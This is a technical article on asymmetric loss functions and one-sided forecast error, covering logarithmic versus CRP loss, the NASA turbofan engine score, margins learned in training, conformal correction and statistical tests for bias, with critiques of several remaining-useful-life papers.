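Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and adds up the squared gap between them. Suppose the outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of *s*. Leaving out a constant, the expected logarithmic loss is

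log *s* + 1/(2*s*²),

and the expected CRP loss is

√(2(1 + *s*²)/π) − *s*/√π.

| Forecast standard deviation | Logarithmic loss | CRP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overconfident) | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 (vague) | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Both losses are lowest for the correct forecast. Of the two wrong forecasts, the vague one does better under logarithmic loss and the overconfident one does better under CRP loss.

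Under CRP loss, forecasting twice the true standard deviation adds exactly twice as much loss as forecasting half of it. The added loss is the area under the squared gap between the forecast and true cumulative curves, so swapping the curves does not change it. Forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 therefore adds as much loss as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. That second case is the same as forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 1, except that both curves are stretched to twice the width, which doubles the area.

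Buchweitz and colleagues prove three general results. The first concerns scale families, whose members differ only in how far they are stretched. CRP loss and energy loss, its extension to several dimensions, penalize overstating the scale by a given factor more than understating it by the same factor. Quadratic loss, based on the squared gap between densities, and Dawid–Sebastiani loss, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance, penalize understatement more. Spherical loss, also based on densities, penalizes both errors equally.

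The second result is that the direction of the asymmetry under logarithmic loss depends on the family of distributions. The loss penalizes overstating the scale less than understating it for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, but more for the inverse gamma. It also penalizes understating less than overstating for the rate of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, and for the shape parameters of several skewed distributions.

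The third result is about location families, whose members differ only by a shift up or down. All these losses penalize a shift up as much as an equal shift down, except that logarithmic loss can penalize them differently if the distribution is asymmetric. Suppose a delivery takes at least two days, plus an exponentially distributed delay that averages one day. Shifting the forecast half a day earlier adds 0.5 to the expected logarithmic loss. Shifting it half a day later makes the expected loss infinite, because the forecast then gives zero probability to deliveries that take between 2 and 2.5 days, which do happen.

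The results for scales and rates compare errors by the same factor, such as doubling and halving. They can reverse when the errors are instead the same distance from the true value. If the true standard deviation is 1, CRP loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.59 for a forecast of 1.5. Similarly, if a count averages 10, a Poisson forecast of 5 adds 1.93 to the expected logarithmic loss, which is less than the 3.07 added by a forecast of 20 but more than the 0.95 added by a forecast of 15. Whether CRP loss favors overconfidence, or logarithmic loss favors low counts, therefore depends on how the errors are compared.

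### Evidence from real forecasts

The asymmetry affects rankings in practice. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters using the Covid-19 Forecast Hub's weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state from April 2020 to March 2023. On average, the four whose forecasts had the highest variance ranked two places higher under logarithmic loss than under CRP loss, while the four with the lowest variance ranked 1.75 places lower. An ensemble of forecasts from many teams came first under both losses.

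They found the same pattern among the leading teams in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, where nearly 900 teams forecast retail sales. Vaguer forecasts did relatively better under logarithmic loss and sharper ones under CRP loss. Both datasets record only a few quantiles of each forecast, so the researchers had to fill in the rest of the distribution. This could particularly affect logarithmic loss, which depends on the density at a single point.

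Forecasters differ in more than their variance, so the rankings alone don't prove that variance caused the changes. A test on 30 climate models isolates the effect of variance better. The researchers corrected each model's mean for summer temperature extremes, then changed only the spread. Where a model's spread was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and vice versa. For all 30 models, the narrow version had the better average CRP result and the wide version had the better average logarithmic result.

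### Hedging when the future may differ from the past

Proper scores are popular partly because they seem to give forecasters no reason to report anything but their honest opinion. This holds for a forecaster whose distribution already includes every source of uncertainty, but a model fitted to past data usually leaves out the possibility that conditions will change.

Suppose past demand had a standard deviation of 10, but next year's standard deviation is equally likely to be 5 or 20. If the planner has to report a normal distribution with a mean of 100, the best standard deviation to report depends on how the forecast is scored.

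| Score | Best standard deviation to report |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 14.6 |
| CRP loss | 11.5 |
| Quadratic loss | 8.6 |

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that such hedging can reduce expected loss when the scale is as likely to be multiplied by any given factor as divided by it. For exponential distributions, the forecaster should report a wider distribution under CRP loss and a narrower one under quadratic loss. Under logarithmic loss, a wider distribution is best for several families, including the normal and the exponential.

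CRP loss favors a wider forecast here, even though it gave the overconfident forecast the better score earlier. The earlier comparison scored different forecasts against one fixed true distribution. Here, one forecast has to cover two possible true distributions, and CRP loss penalizes missing the wider one more heavily, so the best forecast moves towards it.

None of this contradicts the definition of a proper score. A planner who knew the odds could report an equal mixture of the two possible distributions, which would have a lower expected loss than any single normal distribution under all three scores. Hedging helps because the planner doesn't know the odds or can't report the mixture.

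### Choosing a score

When the costs are known, the most direct test is to work out the decision each forecast would lead to and compare the costs of those decisions. The table shows this comparison for the planner, with a true standard deviation of 10 and spare units costing 1 dollar each.

| Forecast standard deviation | Daily cost if a missing unit costs 4 dollars | Daily cost if a missing unit costs 99 dollars |
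|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.4 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 46.5 |

Of the two wrong forecasts, the overconfident one is better for the shop, whose costs are 4:1, but much worse for the clinic, whose costs are 99:1. CRP loss would select the overconfident forecast for the clinic. It is equivalent to averaging linear loss over every possible split of a fixed total cost between shortages and surpluses, so extreme ratios like the clinic's have little influence on it.

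CRP loss suits a forecast with many users when its errors mostly do them moderate harm. Logarithmic loss is better when an outcome that the forecast treated as nearly impossible could do great harm. But one such outcome can dominate the average loss, and the loss is infinite if the forecast assigned a density of zero to what happened.

The choice of score also matters when averaging over series of different sizes. CRP loss is in the same units as the outcome, so a store whose demand varies by 100 units counts ten times as much as one whose demand varies by 10. If one forecaster predicts twice the true standard deviation at the large store and another does so at the small one, the second scores better under CRP loss, but they tie under logarithmic loss. A forecaster can also improve an average CRP score by skipping the large store, so comparisons should use only the series that every forecaster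 predicted.

Some forecasters weight CRP loss to emphasize certain outcomes, such as extreme temperatures. For positive outcomes, weighting each possible value by its reciprocal gives the same loss for doubling the forecast's scale as for halving it, but different losses for shifting the forecast up and down. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weighting of this kind removes both asymmetries. If two scores rank two forecasters differently, comparing the widths of their forecasts with the actual spread of outcomes can show whether one is overconfident or the other too vague.

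## Training and selecting a model under an asymmetric loss

For its predictions to reflect unequal penalties for errors, a model has to learn the right margin from examples. Training, tuning and testing can each use a different loss, but only the training loss directly shapes the model's predictions. A paper that reports an asymmetric score may therefore describe a model that was trained with a symmetric loss.

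### How unequal pulls reach a balance

Gradient descent moved the program's stored prediction of demand to 130, where the upward pull of shortages balanced the downward pull of surpluses. It works the same way on other losses. The strength of each example's pull is the steepness of the loss at the current error. Under a linear loss, the pull doesn't depend on the size of the error. Under a squared loss it grows in proportion to the error, and under an exponential loss it grows much faster.

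The last layer of a neural network usually adds a constant to every prediction. If training continues until that constant stops changing, the loss gradients that push predictions up and down cancel out across the training set as a whole. If the network can also tell two groups apart, such as new and worn engines, it can learn a different margin for each by balancing those gradients within each group.

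### Two learning rates

One-sided error can also arise without an explicit loss, in an estimate that responds more strongly to surprises in one direction. Let *v* be the estimate and *Y* the outcome. The surprise is *Y* − *v*, so a positive surprise means that the estimate was too low. Suppose the estimate moves by a fraction *r*₊ of each positive surprise and a fraction *r*₋ of each negative one. Its average movement is

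*r*₊ × E[max(*Y* − *v*, 0)] − *r*₋ × E[max(*v* − *Y*, 0)].

This is zero when *r*₊ times the expected shortage equals *r*₋ times the expected surplus. The best prediction under a squared loss that weights underestimates by *r*₊ and overestimates by *r*₋ meets the same condition. The estimate therefore settles around the expectile at level *r*₊/(*r*₊ + *r*₋).

Suppose daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the estimate moves by 4% of each positive surprise and 1% of each negative one. At 100, the expected shortage and surplus are both about 4 units, so the estimate rises by an average of 0.12 units a day. At 110, it falls by an average of about 0.08 units a day. The average change is zero at 105.5, the 0.8 expectile.

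Only the ratio of the rates determines where the estimate settles. Rates of 0.4% and 0.1% would bring it to the same value more slowly, with less fluctuation around it. If the estimate instead moved up by a fixed 4 steps or down by 1, regardless of the size of the error, it would settle around the 80% quantile, 108.4. Some methods for learning value estimates deliberately use unequal rates.

### The margin in the NASA engine score

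The standard data on remaining engine life come from a NASA simulation. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues describe how each simulated engine deteriorates until a measure of its health reaches zero. The score used to evaluate predictions on these data came from a 2008 forecasting contest. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena examined 40 publications that used the data and found that this score was the most common performance measure.

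For a signed error of *e* cycles, the penalty is exp(*e*/10) − 1 for an overestimate and exp(−*e*/13) − 1 for an underestimate. The gradient magnitudes are therefore exp(*e*/10)/10 and exp(−*e*/13)/13. For very small errors, the gradient is 1.3 times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate of the same size, and at 30 cycles it is 2.6 times as large.

To find the margin that the score rewards, suppose an engine's remaining life is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model predicts the expected life plus a margin *m*. The average pulls balance when

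(1/10) × exp(*m*/10 + σ²/200) × Φ(*m*/σ + σ/10) = (1/13) × exp(−*m*/13 + σ²/338) × Φ(σ/13 − *m*/σ).

The equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it for any σ.

| Standard deviation (cycles) | Best margin (cycles) | Share of engines overestimated | Expected score per engine, no margin | Expected score per engine, best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | 41% | 1.43 | 1.37 |
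| 17.5 | −4.9 | 39% | 5.69 | 5.05 |
| 20 | −6.0 | 38% | 9.28 | 7.88 |

When the standard deviation doubles from 10 to 20, the margin grows by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 2 under linear loss and 4 under LINEX.

These margins are small for a score that many engineers treat as a safety measure. A model that minimized the score perfectly would still overestimate the life of about two engines in five. An airline that wanted to overestimate only one in ten would need a different loss, such as a linear one that penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates. With a standard deviation of 17.5 cycles, that loss would give a margin of about −22 cycles.

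Swapping the two constants reverses the margin. *Explicit Context Integrated Recurrent Neural Network for Sensor Data Applications* (2023) says that late predictions are penalized more heavily, but prints 10 as the constant for underestimates and 13 for overestimates. A model trained on that formula would learn to add 2.2 cycles instead of subtracting them when the standard deviation is 10.

Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, trained a network directly on the NASA score. On 100 test engines, its root mean squared error was 17.52 cycles and its total score was 922. Normally distributed errors with the same root mean squared error and no bias would give an average total of about 570. The gap could come from a tendency to overestimate or from a few very large errors, since a single overestimate of 60 cycles adds 402 points. The two totals aren't enough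 to tell which.

### Changing only the penalty

To isolate the effect of a loss, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) compares decision trees trained on squared error with a neural network trained partly on a NASA-style loss, so any difference in their errors could come from the type of model.

In *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*, Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two identical networks to predict the remaining life of industrial machines. They trained on 80% of 10,000 synthetic observations and tested on the rest. Both networks used a weighted squared loss, which penalized overestimates about six times as heavily as underestimates in one network and about twice as heavily in the other.

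| Penalty on overestimates | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 times as heavy | 20.49 | 32.85 |
| About 2 times as heavy | 25.58 | 33.55 |

A plot of the paired errors shows that the network with the heavier penalty gave the lower prediction for most machines, as the theory predicts. Mountasir and colleagues don't report either network's average signed error, so the size of the shift is unknown.

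The milder penalty gave a slightly higher root mean squared error, although with fully trained networks it should give a lower one, because its predictions should be closer to the mean. Each network had only one training run of 20 epochs (passes through the data), with deliberately little tuning, and neither explained more than 14% of the variation in machine life. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how much it reduces accuracy.

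Spieker and Gotlieb (2021), in *Predictive Machine Learning of Objective Boundaries for Solving COPs*, trained models to predict an upper limit on the minimum objective value of a scheduling or packing problem, so that a search program could ignore solutions above that limit. Underestimates are the worse error, because the program finds no solution if the limit is below the true minimum. On problems outside the training set, models trained with a symmetric loss overestimated the minimum about 50% of the time. With an asymmetric loss, the figure was 88% for decision trees and 92% for neural networks.

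The networks' loss penalized underestimates 81 times as heavily as overestimates. If the errors were normal, the best prediction under that loss would be too high about 95% of the time, which is close to the 92% observed. Spieker and Gotlieb report that increasing the asymmetry further caused problems in training. For the trees, they removed the penalty on overestimates. Any prediction that is high enough then has zero loss, so the size of the margin depends on where training starts and when it stops.

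### Tuning on an asymmetric score

A developer can also leave the training loss unchanged and use an asymmetric score to choose the model's settings, such as its number of layers and its learning rate. Tuğrul Hakyemez and Ener Gökhan studied this approach in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (October 2026). Their study covered 75 combinations of five model types, five datasets and three tuning objectives. Four of the datasets were versions of the engine simulation, and the fifth contained records from real hard disks.

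The first objective was to maximize *R*², the share of variation in remaining life that the model explains. The second was to minimize the NASA score, and the third combined the two. Hakyemez and Gökhan also measured "directional imbalance", the absolute difference between the percentages of overestimates and underestimates. An imbalance of 10 points means 55% of errors fall on one side and 45% on the other. The table gives averages over the four engine datasets.

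| Tuning objective | *R*² | Directional imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² | 0.889 | 9.06 |
| NASA score | 0.888 | 9.11 |
| Both | 0.886 | 6.07 |

Tuning on the NASA score left the imbalance almost unchanged, while joint tuning reduced it by about a third. Hakyemez and Gökhan conclude that joint tuning leads to fewer breakdowns from late predictions. Their measure can't support this because it doesn't show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. A model that overestimates 55% of the time has the same imbalance as one that underestimates 55% of the time. The paper's "early" and "late" labels don't show the direction either, because the paper attaches them to the wrong signs.

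Less imbalance isn't necessarily better either. With the study's error standard deviation of about 13.5 cycles, the NASA score is best at a margin of about −3.4 cycles. About 60% of predictions would then be too low, an imbalance of about 20 points. The difference between 9 and 6 points may also be due to chance. A predictor equally likely to err in either direction would have an average imbalance of about 8 points on a test set of 100 engines and about 5 points on one of 250. The average across the four test sets would be 6.5 points, so only a formal test could establish whether joint tuning made a difference.

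The paper never states which loss the models were trained on. If it was squared error, the most common choice, nothing in training pushed the predictions down. Tuning could then only pick out settings that happened to produce lower predictions, which would explain why the NASA score had so little effect on the imbalance.

The tuning sets were also small. Two of the engine datasets had only 15 engines for choosing settings, and the other two had 37 and 39. On one of the larger two, tuning on the NASA score led to a worse score on the test engines (960) than tuning on *R*² did (796).

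### When a few cases dominate the loss

Exponential losses give a few large errors great influence. If errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 17.5 cycles, about 4.6% of them exceed 35 cycles in either direction. These errors account for about 26% of the expected squared error but 43% of the expected NASA score. For this reason, *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* recommends monitoring root mean squared error and mean absolute error alongside the score.

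The high total scores on the hard-disk data in Hakyemez and Gökhan's study don't show that a few disks dominated the results. The totals ranged from about 28,000 to 55,000, compared with about 250 to 1,300 on the engine data, and Hakyemez and Gökhan treat the difference as a sign of instability. But the score is a sum, and the hard-disk test set contains 28,308 daily observations. If the score included all of them, the average penalty was 1 to 2 points per observation, less than the 2.5 to 5.2 points per engine.

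Tuning on the NASA score halved the total score on the hard-disk data, but this may not be a real improvement. The root mean squared error fell from 13.73 to 11.77 days, yet *R*² also fell, from 0.335 to 0.221. On a single set of outcomes, a lower squared error means a higher *R*², so the models were probably tested on different observations. One of the tuned settings was the number of past days a model needs before it can make a prediction, and a longer requirement leaves fewer days to predict. Having fewer predictions can by itself reduce a summed score, so it is safer to tune on an average over the same cases for every model.

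Developers often limit the size of each training update so that a few examples can't cause huge jumps. Abdullah did this when training on the NASA score. The limit can also change the margin, because it weakens the largest updates, which under this score come mostly from large overestimates. If the model learns from one example at a time and the limit is low enough to make every update the same size, the prediction settles at the median and the loss's asymmetry no longer affects it.

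### Margins that are too small on new data

A flexible model usually makes smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones. Because the margin depends on the size of the errors, the model may learn one that is too small. Suppose an airline wants to overestimate only 10% of engines and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 cycles in training. The right margin for the training engines is then −12.8 cycles. If the standard deviation on new engines is 17.5 cycles, the model will overestimate about 23% of them with that margin.

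Spieker and Gotlieb trained decision trees with a loss that was zero only if the model underestimated none of the training problems, yet the trees underestimated 12% of new ones. The researchers added a further margin by moving each training answer part of the way towards the highest possible cost. This reduced underestimates for every type of model. But the margin depends on the distance to the highest possible cost, not on how uncertain the prediction is, so it can be much too large for an easy problem.

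### Re-estimating the margin on held-out data

A more direct fix is to set aside some engines during training, measure the finished model's errors on them, and shift its predictions by the constant that gives the lowest average loss. The number of engines matters more than the number of readings, because readings from one engine tend to be wrong in the same direction. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, therefore treat an engine's entire history as one sample, so a thousand readings from 15 engines count as 15 samples.

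With so few engines, an exponential loss can make the correction very unstable. Suppose a model overestimates seven held-out engines by 10 cycles, underestimates seven by 10 cycles and predicts the fifteenth exactly. The constant correction that minimizes the NASA score is −2.4 cycles. If the model had instead overestimated the fifteenth engine by 60 cycles, the best constant would be −19 cycles.

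A correction based on the ranking of the errors is less sensitive to extreme cases. Conformalized quantile regression applies one to a model that predicts quantiles. It usually corrects both ends of a range, but an airline worried about overestimates needs only the lower end. Suppose it is willing to overestimate 20% of engines:

1. It trains a network on linear loss with overestimates penalized four times as heavily, so that the target is the 20% quantile of remaining life.
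2. It calculates one signed error for each held-out engine and sorts the errors from lowest to highest.
3. With *n* held-out engines, it takes the error in position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and subtracts it from every future prediction.

With 99 held-out engines, this is the 80th error. If it is +6 cycles, the airline lowers every prediction by 6. If it is −2, the network's predictions were lower than necessary, and the airline raises every prediction by 2.

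The method works because the error for a new engine from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the 80th held-out error, and after the correction the chance of an overestimate is at most 20%. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the network is inaccurate. In the example with 15 engines, the method uses the 13th error, which is +10 cycles whether the last engine's error is 0 or 60.

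The 20% limit applies on average over possible sets of held-out engines. With a particular set of 99 engines, the true rate of overestimates will typically be within about 4 percentage points of 20%, but with 15 it can easily be 9 points off. The limit is also an average over all types of engine, so the corrected model might overestimate 5% of new engines and 35% of worn ones. Calculating a separate correction for each type can fix this if there are enough held-out engines of each.

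The airline needs a third group of engines to test the corrected model, because the correction was fitted to the second. The organizers of the 2008 contest enforced a similar separation. According to Ramasso and Saxena, entrants could submit predictions once a day for one test set, but only once for the final set that determined the ranking.

No correction based on held-out data protects against a change in the population. Hakyemez and Gökhan, for example, kept only hard disks that had failed during the period they studied. A margin estimated from those disks may be right for other disks that are about to fail, but it will be too pessimistic for a data center where most disks keep running.

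## Testing whether a predictor errs to one side

A test for one-sided error can check whether a predictor's errors average zero, or whether they lean to one side as far as its loss requires. If demand is evenly spread between 50 and 150 units a day, a planner who orders 130 a day has a bias of +30, which is the right bias when each unit short costs four times as much as each unit left over. A colleague who orders 120 has a smaller bias, +20, but runs short on 30% of days instead of 20%, so that bias is too small for these costs.

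### The average signed error

The basic test for bias divides the average signed error by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of cases. If the predictor is unbiased, the result falls between about −2 and 2 in 95% of large samples.

Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, ran this test on models that predict the cost of workers' compensation claims. They used about 20,500 claims held out of training, which cost about 13,000 on average. The p-value in the table is the probability that an unbiased model would produce an average error at least as far from zero as the one observed.

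| Model | Average signed error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every claim | −24 | 0.95 |
| Linear model of the logarithm of cost | −11,049 | Below 10⁻¹⁸⁷ |
| Boosted decision trees | −2,044 | 0.00000001 |
| Boosted decision trees, corrected | +96 | 0.79 |

The linear model's predictions are far too low because very expensive claims have little influence on an average of logarithms. For the corrected trees, the researchers multiplied every prediction by 1.19, the factor that removed the bias on the training data.

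A high p-value doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, as Fissler and colleagues warn. The figures for the corrected trees imply a standard error of about 360, so the data are compatible with any bias between about −600 and +800. The data would show that the bias is negligible only if that whole interval fell within limits that someone has judged harmless.

The formula for the standard error also assumes independent errors. Suppose a test set contains 20 readings from each of 100 engines, and errors from the same engine have a correlation of 0.5. The 2,000 readings are then as informative about bias as 190 independent ones. If the average error is +1.12 cycles and the standard deviation is 17.5, an analyst who ignores the correlation gets a standard error of 0.39 and finds a highly significant bias. The correct standard error is 1.27, which puts the average less than one standard error from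 zero. Averaging each engine's errors first, then treating the 100 averages as the sample, gives the correct standard error.

Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem. If a planner forecasts the next twelve months' sales every month, one unexpectedly good month makes up to twelve forecasts in a row too low. When the monthly surprises are independent, ten years of these forecasts contain 120 errors but only about as much information about bias as ten independent errors. A Newey–West standard error, which accounts for correlations between nearby errors, can correct for this in a long series, but no correction is very reliable with the equivalent of only ten independent errors.

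### The share of overestimates

A sign test counts how many errors are overestimates, regardless of their size. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, a split of 61 to 39 or wider occurs in fewer than 5% of samples of 100 errors.

The average-error test and the sign test can disagree because the first depends on the mean error and the second on the median. A predictor with nine errors of −2 and one of +28 has an average error of +1, although 90% of its errors are negative. The sign test is less sensitive to extreme errors, but it can therefore miss a few very large overestimates.

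If a predictor targets a quantile, its share of overestimates can be compared directly with the target. For example, the planner's orders should cover demand on 80% of days. Over 1,000 independent days, the standard error of that share is about 1.3 percentage points, so a share between about 77.5% and 82.5% is compatible with the target.

### Subgroups and levels of uncertainty

Opposite biases in different groups can cancel out in the average error. The model that gave every workers' compensation claim the same prediction had an average error close to zero, but it underestimated women's claims and overestimated men's. The women's errors contributed −934 to the overall average and the men's +910.

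Under an asymmetric loss, errors also need checking at different levels of uncertainty, because the right margin depends on the spread of outcomes. Suppose a planner wants to cover demand on 80% of days, and demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 units in one half of the year and 20 in the other. If the planner always adds 8.4 units to expected demand, which would be the right margin for a standard deviation of 10, they cover demand on 95% of days in the quiet half and 66% in the volatile half. The overall figure is 81%, which is close to the target even though the margin is too large in one half and too small in the other.

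Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and none of them has a real bias, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Requiring a p-value below 0.0025 in each group brings the chance back to about 5%, but makes real biases harder to detect. Biases are also hard to detect in small groups. In a group of ten engines with a standard deviation of 17.5 cycles, the standard error is 5.5 cycles, and a test at the 5% level will often miss a bias of 10 cycles. The safest course is to choose a few groups in advance and check any surprising result on new data.

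### Why outcomes make misleading groups

Cases have to be grouped by something known when the prediction was made, because grouping them by outcome can make an ideal predictor look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a grocery item that sold 1,234 times in a day. Ideal forecasts for such days average less than 1,234, because days with very high sales include many on which demand was unexpectedly high.

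Suppose a planner's forecasts are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and demand varies around each forecast with a standard deviation of 10. On days when the planner predicts 110, demand averages 110, so the forecasts are unbiased. But on days when demand is 120, the forecasts average 110, which looks like an underestimate of 10. On days when demand is 80, they average 90, which looks like an overestimate of 10.

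*Beyond the record* (2026), a paper on AI weather forecasts, explains that evaluating only the most extreme observed temperatures raises the average outcome in the sample without changing any forecast. The forecasts can therefore seem to underpredict by more as the threshold rises, even if nothing limits how extreme they can be. A forecaster who expects such an evaluation also has a reason to exaggerate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and Tichy both recommend grouping by the forecast instead.

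### Regressing outcomes on predictions

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, named after two economists who introduced it in 1969, tests for bias at every level of prediction at once. It fits the line

outcome = *a* + *b* × prediction.

If the average outcome always equals the prediction, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The table shows three faulty predictors of a demand that averages 100 units but has a different expected value each day.

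| Fault | Average signed error | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 units too high | +30 | −30 | 1 |
| Always 10% too high | +10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Twice as far from 100 as it should be | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

The last predictor gives 120 when it should give 110, and 80 when it should give 90. Its average error is zero, so the problem shows up only in the regression. The regression's intercept of 50 is the expected outcome when the prediction is zero, which may never occur, so it doesn't mean that predictions are 50 units off. The usual test therefore checks *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 together.

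The outcome has to be on the left of the equation. Regressing predictions on outcomes instead gives a slope of 0.5 for the ideal planner with forecasts around 100, for the same reason that grouping by outcome misleads. The regression also needs predictions that vary, so it can't test a planner who orders 130 every day. Because it fits a straight line, it can miss curved errors, such as predictions that are too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle. A reliability diagram, which plots the average outcome at each level of prediction without assuming a straight line, can reveal these. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) covers reliability diagrams for quantiles and expectiles as well as means.

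### Testing a predictor against its own target

A predictor trained on an asymmetric loss should usually fail the ordinary regression test. If demand has a standard deviation of 10 and the planner correctly adds 8.4 units to expected demand every time, the regression gives *a* = −8.4 and *b* = 1. If the standard deviation is always 10% of expected demand, the correct orders are 8.4% above expected demand and *b* is 0.92.

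Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations*, replace the average outcome with the feature that the loss targets. For the planner, an 80% quantile regression fits the line below which 80% of outcomes fall, given the order. That line has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 if the orders are right. An expectile regression provides the same test for a predictor trained on weighted squared errors.

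In a study of the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US economic growth from 1969 to 2000, the ordinary regression rejected *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, but quantile regressions at levels of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 did not. The forecasts were therefore biased, but compatible with a loss function that penalizes overestimates of growth somewhat more than underestimates. The researchers tried a range of levels because they didn't know the Federal Reserve's loss function, so the result is closer to an estimate of that function than to a test against a known one.

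When the loss is known, a simpler test works without a regression. If the predictions are the best ones for that loss, the slope of the loss should average zero over many cases, apart from chance. The table gives the quantity to average for each loss, where *e* is the signed error. Dividing the average by its standard error gives a test like the one for bias.

| Loss or target | Value for an overestimate | Value for an underestimate |
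|---|---|---|
| Mean | *e* | *e* |
| 80% quantile | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 expectile | *e* | 4*e* |
| LINEX | 1 − exp(−*ae*) | 1 − exp(−*ae*) |
| NASA engine score | exp(*e*/10)/10 | −exp(−*e*/13)/13 |

Opposite faults can cancel out in the average, so this test too should be run separately for each subgroup and level of uncertainty. Guler and colleagues note that the slopes should also be unrelated to any information the forecaster had. For example, if shortages are too common on Mondays, the planner could have used the day of the week to choose better orders.

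### A claim of caution that the figures don't support

Abdullah states that training on the NASA score gave the engine-life network a statistically significant shift towards caution, with most of its errors negative.

The preprint's results table gives an average error of +1.12 cycles and a standard deviation of 17.49 over 100 test engines. The standard error is about 1.75, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.3 to +4.6. The average is on the unsafe side of zero but not statistically distinguishable from it. It is about 3.4 standard errors above the margin of about −5 cycles that would minimize the expected loss if the errors were normal. Averaging the slopes of the NASA score would avoid assuming normality, but requires the error for each engine.

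Most of the errors could still be negative. The average absolute error was 12.92 cycles, so the 100 absolute errors total 1,292 cycles, while the signed errors total +112. The overestimates therefore total about 702 cycles and the underestimates about 590. If the network underestimated 55 engines, for example, it did so by 10.7 cycles on average and overestimated the other 45 by 15.6. If most errors are underestimates, the overestimates must be larger on average, which is worrying when large overestimates are the most dangerous errors.

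A majority of 55 of the 100 engines would also be unremarkable, since a predictor equally likely to err in either direction would produce a split at least that uneven in about 37% of samples. Abdullah reports neither a count nor a sign test. Even if the network had learned the right margin and underestimated 61% of engines in the long run, a sign test on 100 engines would detect the imbalance only slightly more than half the time.

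The preprint also gives conflicting figures. Its results section reports a root mean squared error of 17.52 cycles and a total score of 922, but its discussion gives 19.34 and 1,167. The average and standard deviation in the table match the results section's figures. The discussion calls 1,167 "superior" to a score of about 980 for a network trained on squared error, although lower scores are better. A score of 922 would be about 6% better than that network's, and 1,167 would be 19% worse.

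### Why a total score can't show direction

*Predictive Maintenance*, the 2026 study of combat aircraft engines, trained its network with squared error, which penalizes early and late predictions equally. It infers a "risk-averse predictive tendency" from total NASA scores of 320 on one set of 100 engines and 1,534 on another of 248. For the first set, it also reports an average error of −0.12 cycles with a standard deviation of 13.28. The standard error is 1.33 cycles, so the average error is statistically indistinguishable from zero and shows no sign of caution. Elsewhere, the study describes the network as free from systematic early or late predictions.

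A total of 320 for 100 engines could come from predictions that are all 14.4 cycles too high or all 18.7 cycles too low. More realistically, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 13.28 cycles have an expected total of about 320 if their average is either +3.4 or −10.3 cycles. If their average is zero, the expected total is about 262.

The study also credits the network with reducing dangerous overestimates because it scored lower than a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, which scored 399. But the network was also more accurate overall, with a root mean squared error of 13.28 compared with 15.54. Unbiased normal errors of those sizes would give scores of about 262 and 395. Smaller errors in both directions can therefore explain a reduction of this size without any shift towards lower predictions.

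The study's other evidence is that the network tended to underestimate remaining life when the true value was high. An unbiased predictor would show the same pattern when engines are grouped by their true remaining life. The researchers had also capped remaining life at 125 cycles in the training data, which gave the network little training signal to predict more than that. Errors for the healthiest engines would therefore mostly be underestimates.

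### How many cases a test needs

An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the 5% level needs about

7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ bias)²

independent cases. With Abdullah's standard deviation of 17.49, detecting a shift of 2 cycles takes about 600 engines. A test set of 100 would detect it only about 21% of the time. Halving the shift to 1 cycle raises the requirement to about 2,400.

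Detecting a full margin of −4.9 cycles takes far fewer engines, about 100. Abdullah's test set was therefore just large enough to have a good chance of revealing the bias the loss should have produced, but far too small to rule out a slight one. If the errors are normally distributed, a sign test needs more cases than a test of the average, about 940 for a 2-cycle shift.

A larger training set doesn't make up for having too few test cases. In simulations of the quantile version of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, Guler and colleagues found that the number of forecasts available for testing mattered more than the amount of data used to make them.

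### Missing cases

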